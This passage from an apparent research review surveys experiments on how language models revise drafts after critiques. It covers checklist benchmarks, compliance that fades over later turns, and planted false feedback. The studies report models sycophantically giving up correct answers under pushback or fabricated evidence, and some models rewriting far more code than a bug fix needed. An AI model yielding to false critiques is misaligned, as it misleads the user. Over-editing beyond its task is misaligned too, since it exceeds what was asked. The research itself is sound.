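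The question-answering results are poor evidence about how models handle correct critiques, because the "corrections" were deliberately false. One was that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria. ChatGPT accepted only 6.5% of such statements. Yan and colleagues count this as stubbornness, but many users would want a model to reject false statements. The email task is a fairer test because its requests concerned how the user wanted an email written.

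| Model | Accepted the request | Followed it when asked again at once | Followed it after three unrelated exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98% | 81% | 59% |
| Claude 2 | 95% | 68% | 39% |
| ChatGPT | 92% | 47% | 30% |
| Llama 2 13B | 82% | 42% | 2% |

The model's agreement was therefore a poor predictor of what it would do next, even with no other conversation in between. The models are now several generations old, so the size of the drop is of historical interest. The same weakness would matter in a long revision, where a correction from the first round must still be in place in the fifth.

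Yan and colleagues also tried a remedy, a small classifier that found the earlier correction that applied to the current request and placed it directly before that request. This raised Llama 2 13B's compliance from 15% to 58% in translation conversations with several corrections. Asking the model to repeat the correction before responding brought no further gain (56%). Many of its failures thus came from losing track of the correction rather than from inability or refusal to apply it.

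## Critiques with several points: experiments with checklists

In the answer-key experiments, models had one wrong answer to correct at a time. Critiques of essays, reports and programs usually raise several points, and a model may address only some of them. Researchers can count the points it addresses by basing the critique on the checklist items that the draft fails and grading the revision against the same checklist.

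This produces two scores. For a critique with k points, let sⱼ be 1 if the revision satisfies point j and 0 if it does not. Then

share of points met = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ) / k

full success = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ

A revision that satisfies nine of ten points scores 90% on the first measure but zero on the second, because the second multiplies the points' scores together and one of them is zero.

### Why full success is rare

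Suppose a model satisfies each of five points 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that a revision satisfies all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Another 33% of revisions miss exactly one point. To satisfy all five in 90% of revisions, the model would have to satisfy each one about 98% of the time.

The points in a real critique are rarely independent. If a model succeeds on 90% of points and each critique has five, the share of revisions that succeed on every point can be anywhere from 50%, when no two failures fall in the same revision, to 90%, when each revision with a failure fails on all five points.

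*SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how the rate at which models satisfy every request falls as requests accumulate. It added up to five style requests, such as a maximum line length or a particular documentation format, to each of 1,140 Python tasks, and a program checked whether each request was met. In one version of the test, the model first wrote the code, then received the requests one at a time and revised after each. The final code had to satisfy all of them. The middle column below is the first column raised to the fifth power.

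| Model | One request | Five requests, if independent | Five requests, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 89.1% | 56.2% | 44.0% |
| o4-mini | 88.5% | 54.3% | 41.8% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 87.0% | 49.9% | 42.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 86.4% | 48.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5 | 84.9% | 44.1% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.6% | 43.2% | 33.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.7% | 30.2% | 21.8% |

Six of the seven models did worse than they would have if each request succeeded or failed independently. A likely reason is that a model can satisfy the first request and then undo that change while dealing with the fourth. The models date from 2025, and the researchers had removed requests that an earlier test found too easy, so how steeply the scores fell matters more here than the absolute scores.

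Small grading errors compound in the same way, so a judge that is slightly too lenient on each instruction can greatly overstate how often responses follow all of them. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) gave models writing tasks with up to ten compatible instructions. On tasks with five instructions, a checking program found that 57.4% of responses followed every instruction, while GPT-4o as judge put the figure at 81.5%. Assuming independence, these rates correspond to success on about 90% and 96% of individual instructions. With a longer list, the rates of full success were 21.3% and 65.7%.

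### Five attempts with feedback

Yen and colleagues' Seq@K is the share of tasks that a model solves within K attempts when it receives feedback after each failure. The model sees the task, its earlier attempts and the feedback on them, and it stops as soon as an attempt passes. They compare this with Pass@K, in which the model makes K separate attempts without seeing feedback or its earlier work. Both measures allow K attempts, so a higher Seq@K can't come simply from having more chances.

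They ran 16 models on seven sets of tasks covering coding, following complex instructions, medical advice, research reports and the application of specialist rules. There were three kinds of feedback:

- Binary feedback told the model only that its attempt had failed.
- Raw feedback passed on the grader's results. For code, this meant up to two failed tests with the expected and actual outputs. For instruction-following tasks, it was a verdict on each criterion.
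- In the third arrangement, a critic model wrote comments, either with or without access to the grading criteria. The critic was sometimes the same model that wrote the attempts.

Some models gained much more from feedback than others that solved about as many tasks without it. On one set of 40 coding tasks, Sonnet 4.6 solved 35.8% with five independent attempts and Qwen3 Coder Flash solved 32.5%. When given details of the failed tests, Sonnet solved 97.5% and Qwen 45.8%. Across 26 pairings of a model with a set of non-coding tasks, the gain from independent retries was almost uncorrelated with the gain from feedback (−0.08). But the 95% interval runs from −0.47 to 0.31, so a moderate correlation in either direction is possible.

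The request-by-request labels show how far the models followed the feedback in the 842 revisions that remained after the researchers excluded faulty tasks and feedback without a valid request:

| What the revision did | Revisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied no request, even partly | 186 | 22% |
| Satisfied at least one request fully or partly, but not all fully | 289 | 34% |
| Fully satisfied every request | 367 | 44% |

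These shares probably make models look worse than a sample of first revisions would. A run ends when an attempt passes, so a task the model fixes at once contributes one revision, while a task it never solves can contribute four. The revisions that addressed the least feedback almost never passed, and the success rate rose with the share of feedback addressed.

Some of the failures could be detected without a judge. Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted an identical program in 48% of its revised coding attempts and DeepSeek V3.2 in 6%, while Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did. In one case, the task description mistakenly omitted the name of the function that the tests called, `any_account_below_zero`, but the feedback supplied it. Qwen resubmitted its first program twice, then remarked in its fourth attempt that the task seemed to contain a copy-paste error, but still kept the old name. Its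 fifth attempt was identical to its first. Given the same feedback, Sonnet renamed its function and passed on the second attempt. The main coding comparisons exclude this faulty task.

GPT-5.2 made a similar mistake in prose when, as the side-jobs assistant, it kept changing its recommendation instead of declining the question about painting. Gemini 3 Flash received the same kind of feedback on this task, added the refusal in its third attempt and passed on its fourth, so the request was clear enough to follow.

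### Every request met, but the attempt still fails

Revisions that satisfied every request but broke something else were most common in the tasks with many separate criteria. Coding revisions could also fail because the feedback listed at most two failed tests, and the program might have had other faults.

One task asked a model to review material for a podcast against 18 requirements on ethics and safety. GPT-5.2 criticised and revised its own review, with these results:

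| Attempt | Requirements not met |
|---|---|
| 1 | Flag damaging generalisations; flag discriminatory questions; don't rewrite seriously unethical content; use the three set status labels |
| 2 | Flag discriminatory questions; don't rewrite seriously unethical content; use the status labels |
| 3 | Flag damaging generalisations; use the status labels |
| 4 | Flag damaging generalisations |
| 5 | Don't rewrite seriously unethical content |

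The number of failures fell from four to one, but no attempt passed. In its last revision, the model dealt with the generalisations but proposed new wording where the criteria called for referring the problem to someone else. The two requirements were compatible, and the conflict came from how the model chose to satisfy one of them. Some of the other changes may be due to the grader, which became more lenient about the status labels in later rounds.

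Opus 4.7 had a similar problem on the same task. Its remaining failure moved from one requirement to another before the model passed on the fourth attempt. In both cases, checking only the points in the latest critique would have missed the new failure.

The researchers used the set of tasks on specialist rules to measure repairs and breaks separately. They compared each first attempt with the later attempt that met the most criteria.

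| What the model received | Failed criteria repaired | Satisfied criteria broken |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (independent attempts) | 36.5% | 2.2% |
| Binary feedback | 34.4% | 1.8% |
| Critique written without the grading criteria | 36.8% | 2.9% |
| Critique written with the grading criteria | 73.8% | 2.1% |

Without any critique, the best of several fresh attempts met more than a third of the failed criteria. Critics who knew the criteria raised that share by about 37 percentage points, while critics who didn't know them barely raised it. The латter critics' comments may have been reasonable, but they evidently did not lead the model to fix what the grader was checking.

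The break rates look low partly because they come from each run's best attempt, which leaves out requirements broken in the other attempts. Even a low rate matters on a long list. If a draft meets 17 requirements and a revision has an independent 2% chance of breaking each one, 29% of revisions will break at least one. The same calculation applies if the grader wrongly fails 2% of satisfied requirements, so some apparent breaks on long lists may be grading errors.

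### Naming all of the faults, half of them or none

*RefineBench* tests how much a model's success depends on being told what is wrong. It has 1,000 problems in 11 domains, with mathematics, the humanities and social sciences, and law among the largest. The problems have an average of 9.9 checklist items each. Six experts reviewed the items for 100 problems and judged 96% of the items appropriate.

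A model answers a problem and then has up to four chances to revise. In the guided setting, the feedback lists every checklist item that the last answer failed. In the unguided setting, the model decides what to change and when to stop. GPT-4.1 grades each item yes or no, and the main score counts only answers that satisfy every item.

| Model | First answer | After four revisions, unguided | After one revision, guided | After four revisions, guided |
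|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 81.7% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 76.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 64.8% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.5% | 8.6% | 54.6% | 88.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 15.9% | 30.1% |

Unguided revision hardly helped any of these models. Explicit feedback helped all of them, though it helped the smallest much less. The results with feedback are close to a best case for critique, because the feedback came from the same checklist used for grading. Users' comments are rarely as complete or as closely matched to the final test.

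After one guided revision, Qwen2.5 satisfied 88.5% of individual checklist items, but only 54.6% of its answers were complete. If each answer had ten items that were satisfied independently, about 30% of answers would have been complete, so Qwen2.5's failures must have been concentrated in certain answers. GPT-5's failures were even more concentrated. It satisfied 70.5% of items and completed 64.8% of answers, so its incomplete answers satisfied only about 16% of their items on average, compared with 81% for Claude Opus 4.1. The experiment limited output to 10,000 tokens, so GPT-5 may have produced some empty or truncated answers. If it did, its low guided score is weak evidence that it ignores feedback.

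The share of complete answers can also rise while other answers get worse. Between the first and second guided revisions, Llama 3.1 70B's share of complete answers rose from 43.2% to 59.2%, but its share of satisfied items fell from 83.4% to 81.7% because the incomplete answers lost more items than the others gained. Without guidance, DeepSeek-R1's share of complete answers hardly changed over four revisions (8.1% to 7.9%), while its share of satisfied items dropped from 44.8% to 34.5%. Reporting only complete answers would have missed most of this decline.

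The researchers also ran a partly guided test that disclosed only half of the checklist items. The models accurately fixed the faults the feedback named but still struggled with the others. Critics therefore can't count on a model to treat a few comments as examples and look for similar faults elsewhere.

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% when it had the complete checklist but no feedback on which items it had failed, so most of the gain from guidance came from learning the grading criteria. Missing a checklist item differs from overlooking an obvious mistake, because a sensible answer can omit something that a particular checklist requires.

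### How many comments do people act on?

The best large study of how often people follow critiques doesn't allow a direct comparison with models. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), by Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, describes an experiment at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference where academics review the submitted papers. The researchers randomly selected about half of the reviews to receive feedback from an AI system, which asked reviewers to make vague criticisms more specific, pointed to passages that might answer their questions, and flagged unprofessional remarks. Reviewers could ignore the feedback.

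Feedback went to 18,946 reviews, usually three or four comments each, and 26.6% of the reviewers then updated their review. The reviewers who made updates acted on an average of 69.3% of the comments. Taken together, all reviewers who received feedback acted on 17.7% of the comments.

The higher figure comes from a self-selected group. Reviewers who submitted early were more likely to update, and presumably so were those who found the comments useful. The feedback did cause more updating, since reviews were randomly assigned and only 9.4% of those in the control group changed. But the experiment can't show how many comments the reviewers who got feedback but didn't update would have followed if required to revise. Ignoring an AI comment wasn't necessarily a failure, because the comment may have been wrong or trivial.

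The scoring was also lenient, because Claude Sonnet 3.5 compared the old and new reviews and counted a comment if the reviewer had clearly used some part of it. Yen and colleagues, by contrast, distinguish partial from full compliance. The model matched the researchers' hand labels on 92% of 222 comments, and the researchers later attributed most of the disagreements to their own labelling mistakes.

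A fair test of whether people or models follow critiques better would give both the same drafts and comments, require both to revise, and score the results by the same rule. The 69.3% and 17.7% figures do not come from such a test, so the first does not show that people do better than models, nor the second that they do worse.

### Which points get dropped?

Each point on a longer list is less likely to succeed. ICLR reviewers who received more comments acted on a smaller share of them. Reviewers who updated their reviews acted on 12,222 of 18,322 comments, or 66.7%. The average per reviewer was higher, at 69.3%, because people with many comments count for more in the total. Harada and colleagues found that models' success on individual instructions also fell as more were added, even though the instructions were compatible. Chen and colleagues ran a related test on research reports, with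 one to four requested changes.

Adding requests can also damage the rest of the work. Zhong and colleagues measured functional regression, the proportional drop in the share of programs that pass their original tests. When models revised after each request, regression rose from an average of 3.2% with one request to 9.3% with five. When models received the original task and all the requests together, regression rose only from 2.5% to 5.8%, but they satisfied all the requests less often. Sending comments one at a time may therefore lead models to carry out more of them but put the rest of the program at greater risk. However, the models that received everything together had no draft to revise, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a critic sent all the comments on an existing draft at once.

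The order of the requests also mattered. Models satisfied the first request most often when all the requests came together, and the last one most often when they came in successive rounds. On the everyday programming tasks, models satisfied the middle requests least often. The order was random, so the middle requests are unlikely to have been harder. In successive rounds, models may have satisfied the last request most often because later edits undid earlier ones, or because models pay more attention to the latest message.

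When Yen and colleagues replaced a model's attempts from earlier rounds with a summary, success fell by 14.4 percentage points on medical questions and 6.1 points on specialist rules, but hardly changed in coding. A summary may leave out details needed to keep an earlier correction in place, but the researchers did not trace which corrections disappeared, so this explanation is untested.

There is less evidence about difficulty. In the early expert ratings, GPT-4 did much better at removing material than at covering a question more fully. But in the ICLR study, reviewers acted on 14% to 18% of each kind of comment, with no significant difference between kinds. These categories describe a comment's subject, such as methods or figures, so each can include both easy and hard requests.

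Conflicts between points are harder still to assess, because Zhong et al. and Harada et al. both deliberately left out incompatible instructions. We can't use their results to predict what a model would drop if one reviewer asked for a shorter report and another asked for three new sections.

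## Mistaken critiques: experiments with planted wrong feedback

Nearly all of the requests in the checklist experiments were valid, but critics outside the laboratory are less reliable. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) found that developers rejected 56.3% of the reviews from CodeRabbit, an AI tool that comments on proposed code changes, mainly because its suggestions were invalid or didn't fit the project's coding practices. A coding agent that handles such reviews in place of a developer has to work out which comments to ignore.

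### Two rates, not one

What a good revision does depends on whether the draft is right on the disputed point and whether the critique is right about it.

| | Critique is right | Critique is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Draft is right** | The critic approves it. Keep it. | The critic objects to it. Keep it anyway. |
| **Draft is wrong** | The critic objects to it. Correct it. | The critic approves it or proposes another wrong answer. Find the right answer anyway. |

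Most experiments concentrate on objections, and two rates describe the results:

abandonment rate = right answers that become wrong after a mistaken critique / all right answers that received one

correction rate = wrong answers that become right after a valid critique / all wrong answers that received one

A bad reviser can score well on either rate alone. Suppose a model has written 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a critic objects to all of them, proposing the right answer in place of each wrong one and a wrong answer in place of each right one.

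| Model | Abandonment rate | Correction rate | Right answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 100% | 100% | 20 |
| Never yields | 0% | 0% | 80 |
| Yields selectively | 10% | 70% | 86 |

A model can get a perfect correction rate by always yielding, or a perfect abandonment rate by never yielding. *Are You Sure?* (2023), an early experiment that challenged models' answers, acknowledged that a "stubborn" model that never changed an answer would get the best possible score on its measure, although few users would want such a model.

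Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, combines the two rates. If a share *a* of the first answers is right, the correction rate is *c* and the abandonment rate is *k*, then objecting to every answer changes accuracy by

(1 − a)c − ak

The result is positive when *a* is below c / (c + k). For the selective model, this threshold is 0.7 / 0.8, or 87.5%, so the objections help it when 80% of its answers are right and would hurt it if 90% were.

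Most critics object to only some answers. If a critic objects to a share *q* of the wrong answers and a share *p* of the right ones, the change becomes (1 − a)qc − apk. If the critic objects to every wrong answer and a quarter of the right ones, the model that always yields gains 20 right answers and loses 20, while the selective model gains 14 and loses 2. The harm from yielding therefore depends on how often the critic is wrong. Experiments with planted errors fix that rate in advance, but users usually don't know it.

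### Objections without reasons

The simplest experiments tell a model that its answer is wrong and give no reason. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues did this in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) with Resonance-8B, a small model they trained to predict the products of chemical reactions. The model first imitated a stronger model's worked answers, then learned from its own correct answers, and finally learned to prefer its correct answers to its incorrect ones. After each of these stages, it answered 5,000 test questions and received the same second message whether its answer was right or wrong.

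| Second message | Right answers abandoned, stages 1 / 2 / 3 | Wrong answers corrected, stages 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral request to review the answer | 5.7% / 3.2% / 3.6% | 1.3% / 1.1% / 1.8% |
| There may be an issue with the answer | 10.6% / 7.8% / 11.7% | 2.8% / 2.9% / 3.9% |
| The answer is incorrect | 31.0% / 21.5% / 32.3% | 6.3% / 6.0% / 6.4% |
| No message, new attempt from scratch | 41.8% / 28.0% / 25.1% | 17.2% / 17.7% / 17.4% |

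The model gave up 22% to 32% of its right answers when told they were wrong, but corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. Part of this gap comes from the task, because a reaction has one recorded product and countless wrong ones, so a random change to an answer will nearly always produce a wrong one.

The new attempts, which are a better comparison, corrected 17% of the wrong answers, almost three times as many as the objection did. The old answer may have held the model back, as failed calls did in Gumaan's experiments with small agents. After the last stage of training, the objection also turned more right answers wrong than a new attempt would have. The researchers did not run the test on their larger model, so the result may not extend beyond small specialist models.

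Lee's own experiment seems to point the other way. Four open models with up to 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The user then wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Lee varied how much the model could write before giving its final answer.

| Model and test | Reply limit (tokens) | Abandonment rate | Correction rate | Change in accuracy (points) |
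|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, ARC | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, ARC | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |

With longer replies, the models corrected many more wrong answers and abandoned about as many right ones as before, or slightly more. Lee concludes that short replies mainly hide self-correction. This is a convincing warning about benchmarks that cut replies short, but it doesn't establish that the objection itself helped. The models first answered with a single letter and no reasoning, so the reply was their first chance to work through the question. A neutral prompt such as "think it through" might have raised accuracy just as much, but Lee didn't test one.

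The abandonment rates are harder to dismiss, because raising the limit on reasoning length did not reduce them. With the longer limit, Qwen3 4B still abandoned 11.3% of the right answers to which it had first given a probability of at least 90%. OLMo-2, the fourth model, opened about 80% of its replies on MMLU with a concession such as "You're right" but abandoned only 20% of its right answers, so counting concessions would greatly overstate its compliance.

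### Recalculating and giving way

Many studies report only a flip rate, the share of answers that change after pushback. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, show how much this measure can leave out. They replayed each conversation with and without a line of pushback, about 760,000 times in all, across eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Six of the models also did arithmetic problems that required tracking two counters through several rounds of a short program. Because these problems have right answers, the researchers could distinguish correcting a mistake from merely giving in to pushback.

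Two Anthropic models changed their answers for very different reasons. One of them, Sonnet 4.6, recalculated because of the pushback. Its replies contained visible working 15% of the time without pushback and 70% to 91% of the time under four of the six polite wordings. Most of those replies (85% to 94%) ended with the right answer. When the user stated the opposite opinion, Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones.

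Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without recalculating. Given the same opposing opinion, it switched to the user's side in 98% of replies with no visible working, and it gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. A flip rate would not distinguish this behaviour from Sonnet's corrections.

The wording of the pushback also matters. On moral dilemmas, where the researchers measured only whether the verdict changed, GPT-5 mini moved by 38 points when a user stated the opposite view and by 5 when a user questioned its answer. Haiku 4.5 moved by 13 points when a user stated the opposite view and by 22 when a user questioned its answer. Across ten models, the sizes of the two shifts were essentially uncorrelated (−0.01).

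### What the SycEval benchmark measured

Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found that SycEval, a well-known benchmark, had mixed up these two kinds of pushback. SycEval compared objections that followed the model's answer with objections in the first message, before the model had answered. The SycEval paper reported that models yielded more often to the early objections (61.75% against 56.52% on mathematics) and attributed the difference to timing. But SycEval uses objections of four strengths, and at the two weakest, the early objections named an alternative answer while the late ones only said that the model was wrong.

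Gupta and colleagues wrote the missing late objection that names an answer and ran five tests with small open models. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched the user's claim by 14 to 49 percentage points. When both early and late objections named an answer, the models yielded less to the early ones in three of the five tests, the opposite of SycEval's result. One test agreed with SycEval, and one showed no significant difference. SycEval tested proprietary models, so the audit doesn't measure how much of its original gap came from naming an answer.

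The audit also found that moving the instruction on answer format from the objection to the question raised yielding by 19 points in one model and lowered it by 8 in another. This comparison used only 36 questions, and the two instructions differed slightly in wording, but the difference between the models was statistically significant. SycEval's objections also included an instruction to respond concisely, which, if Lee is right, would leave a model less room to recover from a mistake.

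The same distinction applies to comments on a draft. "The number of patients is wrong" gives the reviser a number to check, while "the trial had 2,000 patients" gives the reviser words to insert. A model could resist the first kind of comment and copy the second, so an experiment that uses only one kind can't show how the model handles mistaken critiques in general.

### Critiques that give reasons

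Reviewers usually explain their objections, and a false explanation can be persuasive. In *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge*, Ming, Ke and colleagues (2025) studied a common arrangement in which one model judges another's answers. Some of the judges objected without giving reasons, some invented studies and statistics, and some quoted real web pages. The researchers told the answering model to assess the feedback critically and to change its answer only when warranted.

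One of the paper's tests, WinoGrande, makes it easy to see whether a model can tell good objections from bad ones. Each question is a sentence to complete with one of two options, so changing a wrong answer always makes it right. A model that couldn't tell the objections apart at all would change its right and wrong answers equally often. The rates below, calculated from the paper's results, are for judges that invented evidence.

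| Model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 52% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 38% | 58% |
| o3-mini | 10% | 30% |
| o4-mini | 7% | 44% |

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 were about as likely to change a correct answer as a wrong one. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, were more selective, although o4-mini left more than half of its wrong answers unchanged. All five models are from 2024 or 2025.

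Fabricated evidence affected models differently. On ARC-Challenge, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 76.0% after a bare objection and to 54.6% after one with fabricated evidence. o4-mini's accuracy fell from about 98% to 93% after the bare objection but only to 95.4% after the fabricated evidence, possibly because a specific false claim gives a capable model something to check. When judges kept objecting for four rounds, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 often switched between right and wrong answers, while o4-mini was much steadier.

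Judges that quoted web pages reduced accuracy the most, by more than 50% for most models. These results are weaker evidence of gullibility than they look, because the researchers kept only questions for which a web search repeatedly found support for a different answer, and some of those questions may have two correct answers. One question was which product can be made using petroleum as a raw material. The answer in the key was plastic bottles, but the judge pointed out that making aluminium cans uses coke derived from crude oil. A good reviser might mention both, but models acknowledged more than one answer in only 8% to 27% of cases, even when the researchers invited them to do so.

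*Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) comes closer to revision because the model could see its earlier work. Qwen3.5-27B first answered multiple-choice questions that it got right only some of the time. It then received a note from "another participant" naming an answer, with or without an argument. Claude Opus 5.5 had written the false arguments to be as persuasive as possible.

| What the model saw before the note | Right answers abandoned, bare wrong note | With a false argument | Wrong answers corrected, bare correct note | With a true argument |
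|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 27.6% | 40.2% | 80.2% | 95.0% |
| The question and its own worked answer | 1.9% | 20.5% | 23.3% | 71.4% |

When the model could see its earlier reasoning, it ignored nearly all of the wrong notes that came without an argument, but it also ignored most of the right ones. Adding arguments made it much more responsive to both. It accepted true arguments over three times as often as false ones, but persuasive false arguments still led it to abandon a fifth of its right answers.

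The earlier answer protected about as well against false arguments when Ni presented it as another participant's work. This fits Guey and Bougault's finding that models don't defend their own drafts more than other people's text. The protection was less certain when Ni left out questions with disputed answer keys. In Ni's most dramatic result, errors rose from 1% to 67% on questions that the model otherwise almost never missed. But Ni placed the false argument before the question in that test, whereas critics comment on a draft after it is written.

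Agreement among critics adds to the pressure on a model to change its answer. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), a model saw several other models' answers before revising its own. It made many more harmful changes after seeing unanimous wrong answers than helpful changes after seeing unanimous right ones. Asking the model to reason step by step or reflect before revising did not reliably reduce the harmful changes while keeping the helpful ones.

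### Less yielding can mean less correcting

If the same tendency makes a model yield to wrong critiques and act on right ones, a model that resists wrong critiques may also resist right ones. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested four recent models on exam questions with a suggested answer added. When the suggestion came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78%. When it came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, the rates rose to 27% and 98%.

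For half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct, so adopting the suggestion was an improvement. Opus 5 is therefore not necessarily the better model, although it looks better on the user's suggestions alone. If the two halves count equally, Sonnet 5's average of 98% means that it accepted at least 96% of both the correct and the wrong suggestions from trusted sources. Opus 5's average of 27% is much less informative, because it could have accepted just over half of the correct suggestions and none of the wrong ones, or 27% of each.

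Opus 5 might also have been more confident in its answers, and so harder to sway no matter who objected. The researchers therefore compared each model with itself, with and without added instructions not to defer to users. In small open models, they also altered the internal activity directly. When these changes made a model less likely to follow users, they usually made it less likely to follow reliable sources too.

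They then set to zero 1,000 weights that supported yielding to users in each of two small open models. General abilities barely changed, but the models accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources, even when the corrections were right. Yielding to users and accepting reliable corrections thus depend on some of the same weights, at least in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Training can produce the same side effect. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They measured how often a model gave up a right answer when the user suggested a wrong one without evidence, and how often it corrected a wrong answer after reading a relevant note. Training Llama 3.1 8B to stand firm on a set of fact-checking questions lowered the rate at which it gave up right answers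 by 33 points, but also lowered the rate at which it corrected wrong ones by 54 points.

The same kind of training avoided this trade-off for Llama on questions about obscure people and things, reducing its yielding by 42 points and raising its corrections by about 10. Training for both goals together helped, but left a trade-off in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Qwen3 8B was the hardest to improve, probably because it rarely yielded to begin with.

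### A flaw of training or reasonable deference?

Researchers call the habit of giving way to users sycophancy. The usual explanation is that developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people prefer agreeable ones, so the models learn to agree. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three open models whose developers had released a copy from every stage of training. They ran three sycophancy tests on each model's copies from before and after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

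On the SycEval test, the models gave up right answers most often before they were trained as assistants (59% to 78% of the time, versus 43% to 68% for the finished versions). However, models at that stage are erratic and might have changed many of those answers without any pushback. The results make preference training an unlikely main cause in these three models, but earlier training could still be responsible, for example training on sample conversations that models learn to imitate.

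Shapira and colleagues offer a different account, in which yielding is an excessive form of something useful. Users often do know things that a model doesn't, and an objection is evidence even without a reason. Suppose a critic objects to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If a model is 90% sure of its answer, then after an objection the probability that it is right is

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 69%

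and it should probably keep the answer. If it was only 60% sure, the same calculation gives 27%, and it has good reason to look again. On this view, models should yield more when they are unsure and when the critic is reliable.

Huang and Zhang found that a mildly worded opposing opinion moved models about 40 points more on dilemmas where their own verdicts were nearly evenly split than on those where they always gave the same verdict. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, models followed a source more often when the prompt said that it had been more accurate in the past. Whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer made little difference, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models are seeking approval. But this result doesn't rule that idea out, because a habit learned from approval could persist even when the user won't see the answer.

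The deference account explains the direction of these effects better than their size. It can't justify Haiku 4.5 abandoning right answers more readily than wrong ones, or Sonnet 5 accepting nearly every wrong answer from a trusted source. Deference is also hard to justify when the model can check the claim itself. Haiku could have redone the arithmetic, as Sonnet 4.6 did. A user who says that the company's new name has a hyphen probably knows better than the model. But when a critic says that a trial had 2,000 patients and the report gives a different number, the model can look at the report.

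### Wrong comments among right ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from experiments with short answers and a single objection, and there is little evidence on longer revisions. The critique of the trial summary mixed three valid comments with a false one, and none of the experiments above tested how well models tell valid comments from false ones in the same critique.

The valid comments might make the false one more believable, as a good record made a source more persuasive in Shapira and colleagues' tests. Alternatively, a model that checks the first three comments against the trial report might be more likely to check the fourth. Yen and colleagues set aside the revisions that responded to invalid feedback, so their data can't show which happens.

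Evidence about code review is also indirect. The CodeRabbit study shows that mistaken or unwanted comments are common, but the developers who rejected them knew the project and could recognise a deliberate design choice, while an agent may have only the code and the comment.

A direct test would start with a working program that has a few known faults and a review that correctly identifies them. One group of agents would receive that review, and another would receive the same review with a false comment added. Running the program's tests afterwards would show whether agents followed the false comment, and comparing the groups would show whether it also made them less likely to fix the real faults. A third group could receive only the false comment, to test whether agents are more likely to follow it when it appears among correct ones.

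## Rewriting too much: bug-fixing experiments with a known smallest repair

Planted bugs allow a clean test of over-editing because researchers know the smallest fix, the gold repair, in advance and can run tests to check that the model's edit works. Zhu and colleagues published the main study of this kind in September 2026. They used 400 Python functions averaging about ten lines of executable code, and planted one bug in 232 functions and two in the other 168. Typical changes were replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", shifting a list index by one, or swapping a mean for a median. The researchers tested 50 model settings, counting a model with and without extended reasoning as two.

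### One changed line or sixty

One function had an off-by-one boundary error, and changing a single line was enough to pass all five tests. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. Its new code validated the inputs, converted data types, masked missing values and resampled curves, none of which the tests required. Twenty models each tried to fix this function five times. Among the models that passed every time, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60, so the bug did not require a rewrite.

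GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both without extended reasoning, show how much models differ across the whole set. Excess distance is how much larger the model's edit is than the gold repair, averaged over repairs that pass the tests.

| Model | Request | Passed the tests | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Fix the function | 91.8% | 0.070 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Fix it but keep the original code | 93.2% | 0.056 |
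| GPT-5.5 | Fix the function | 80.8% | 0.299 |
| GPT-5.5 | Fix it but keep the original code | 83.5% | 0.157 |
| Mean of all 50 settings | Fix the function | 81.5% | 0.195 |
| Mean of all 50 settings | Fix it but keep the original code | 83.7% | 0.131 |

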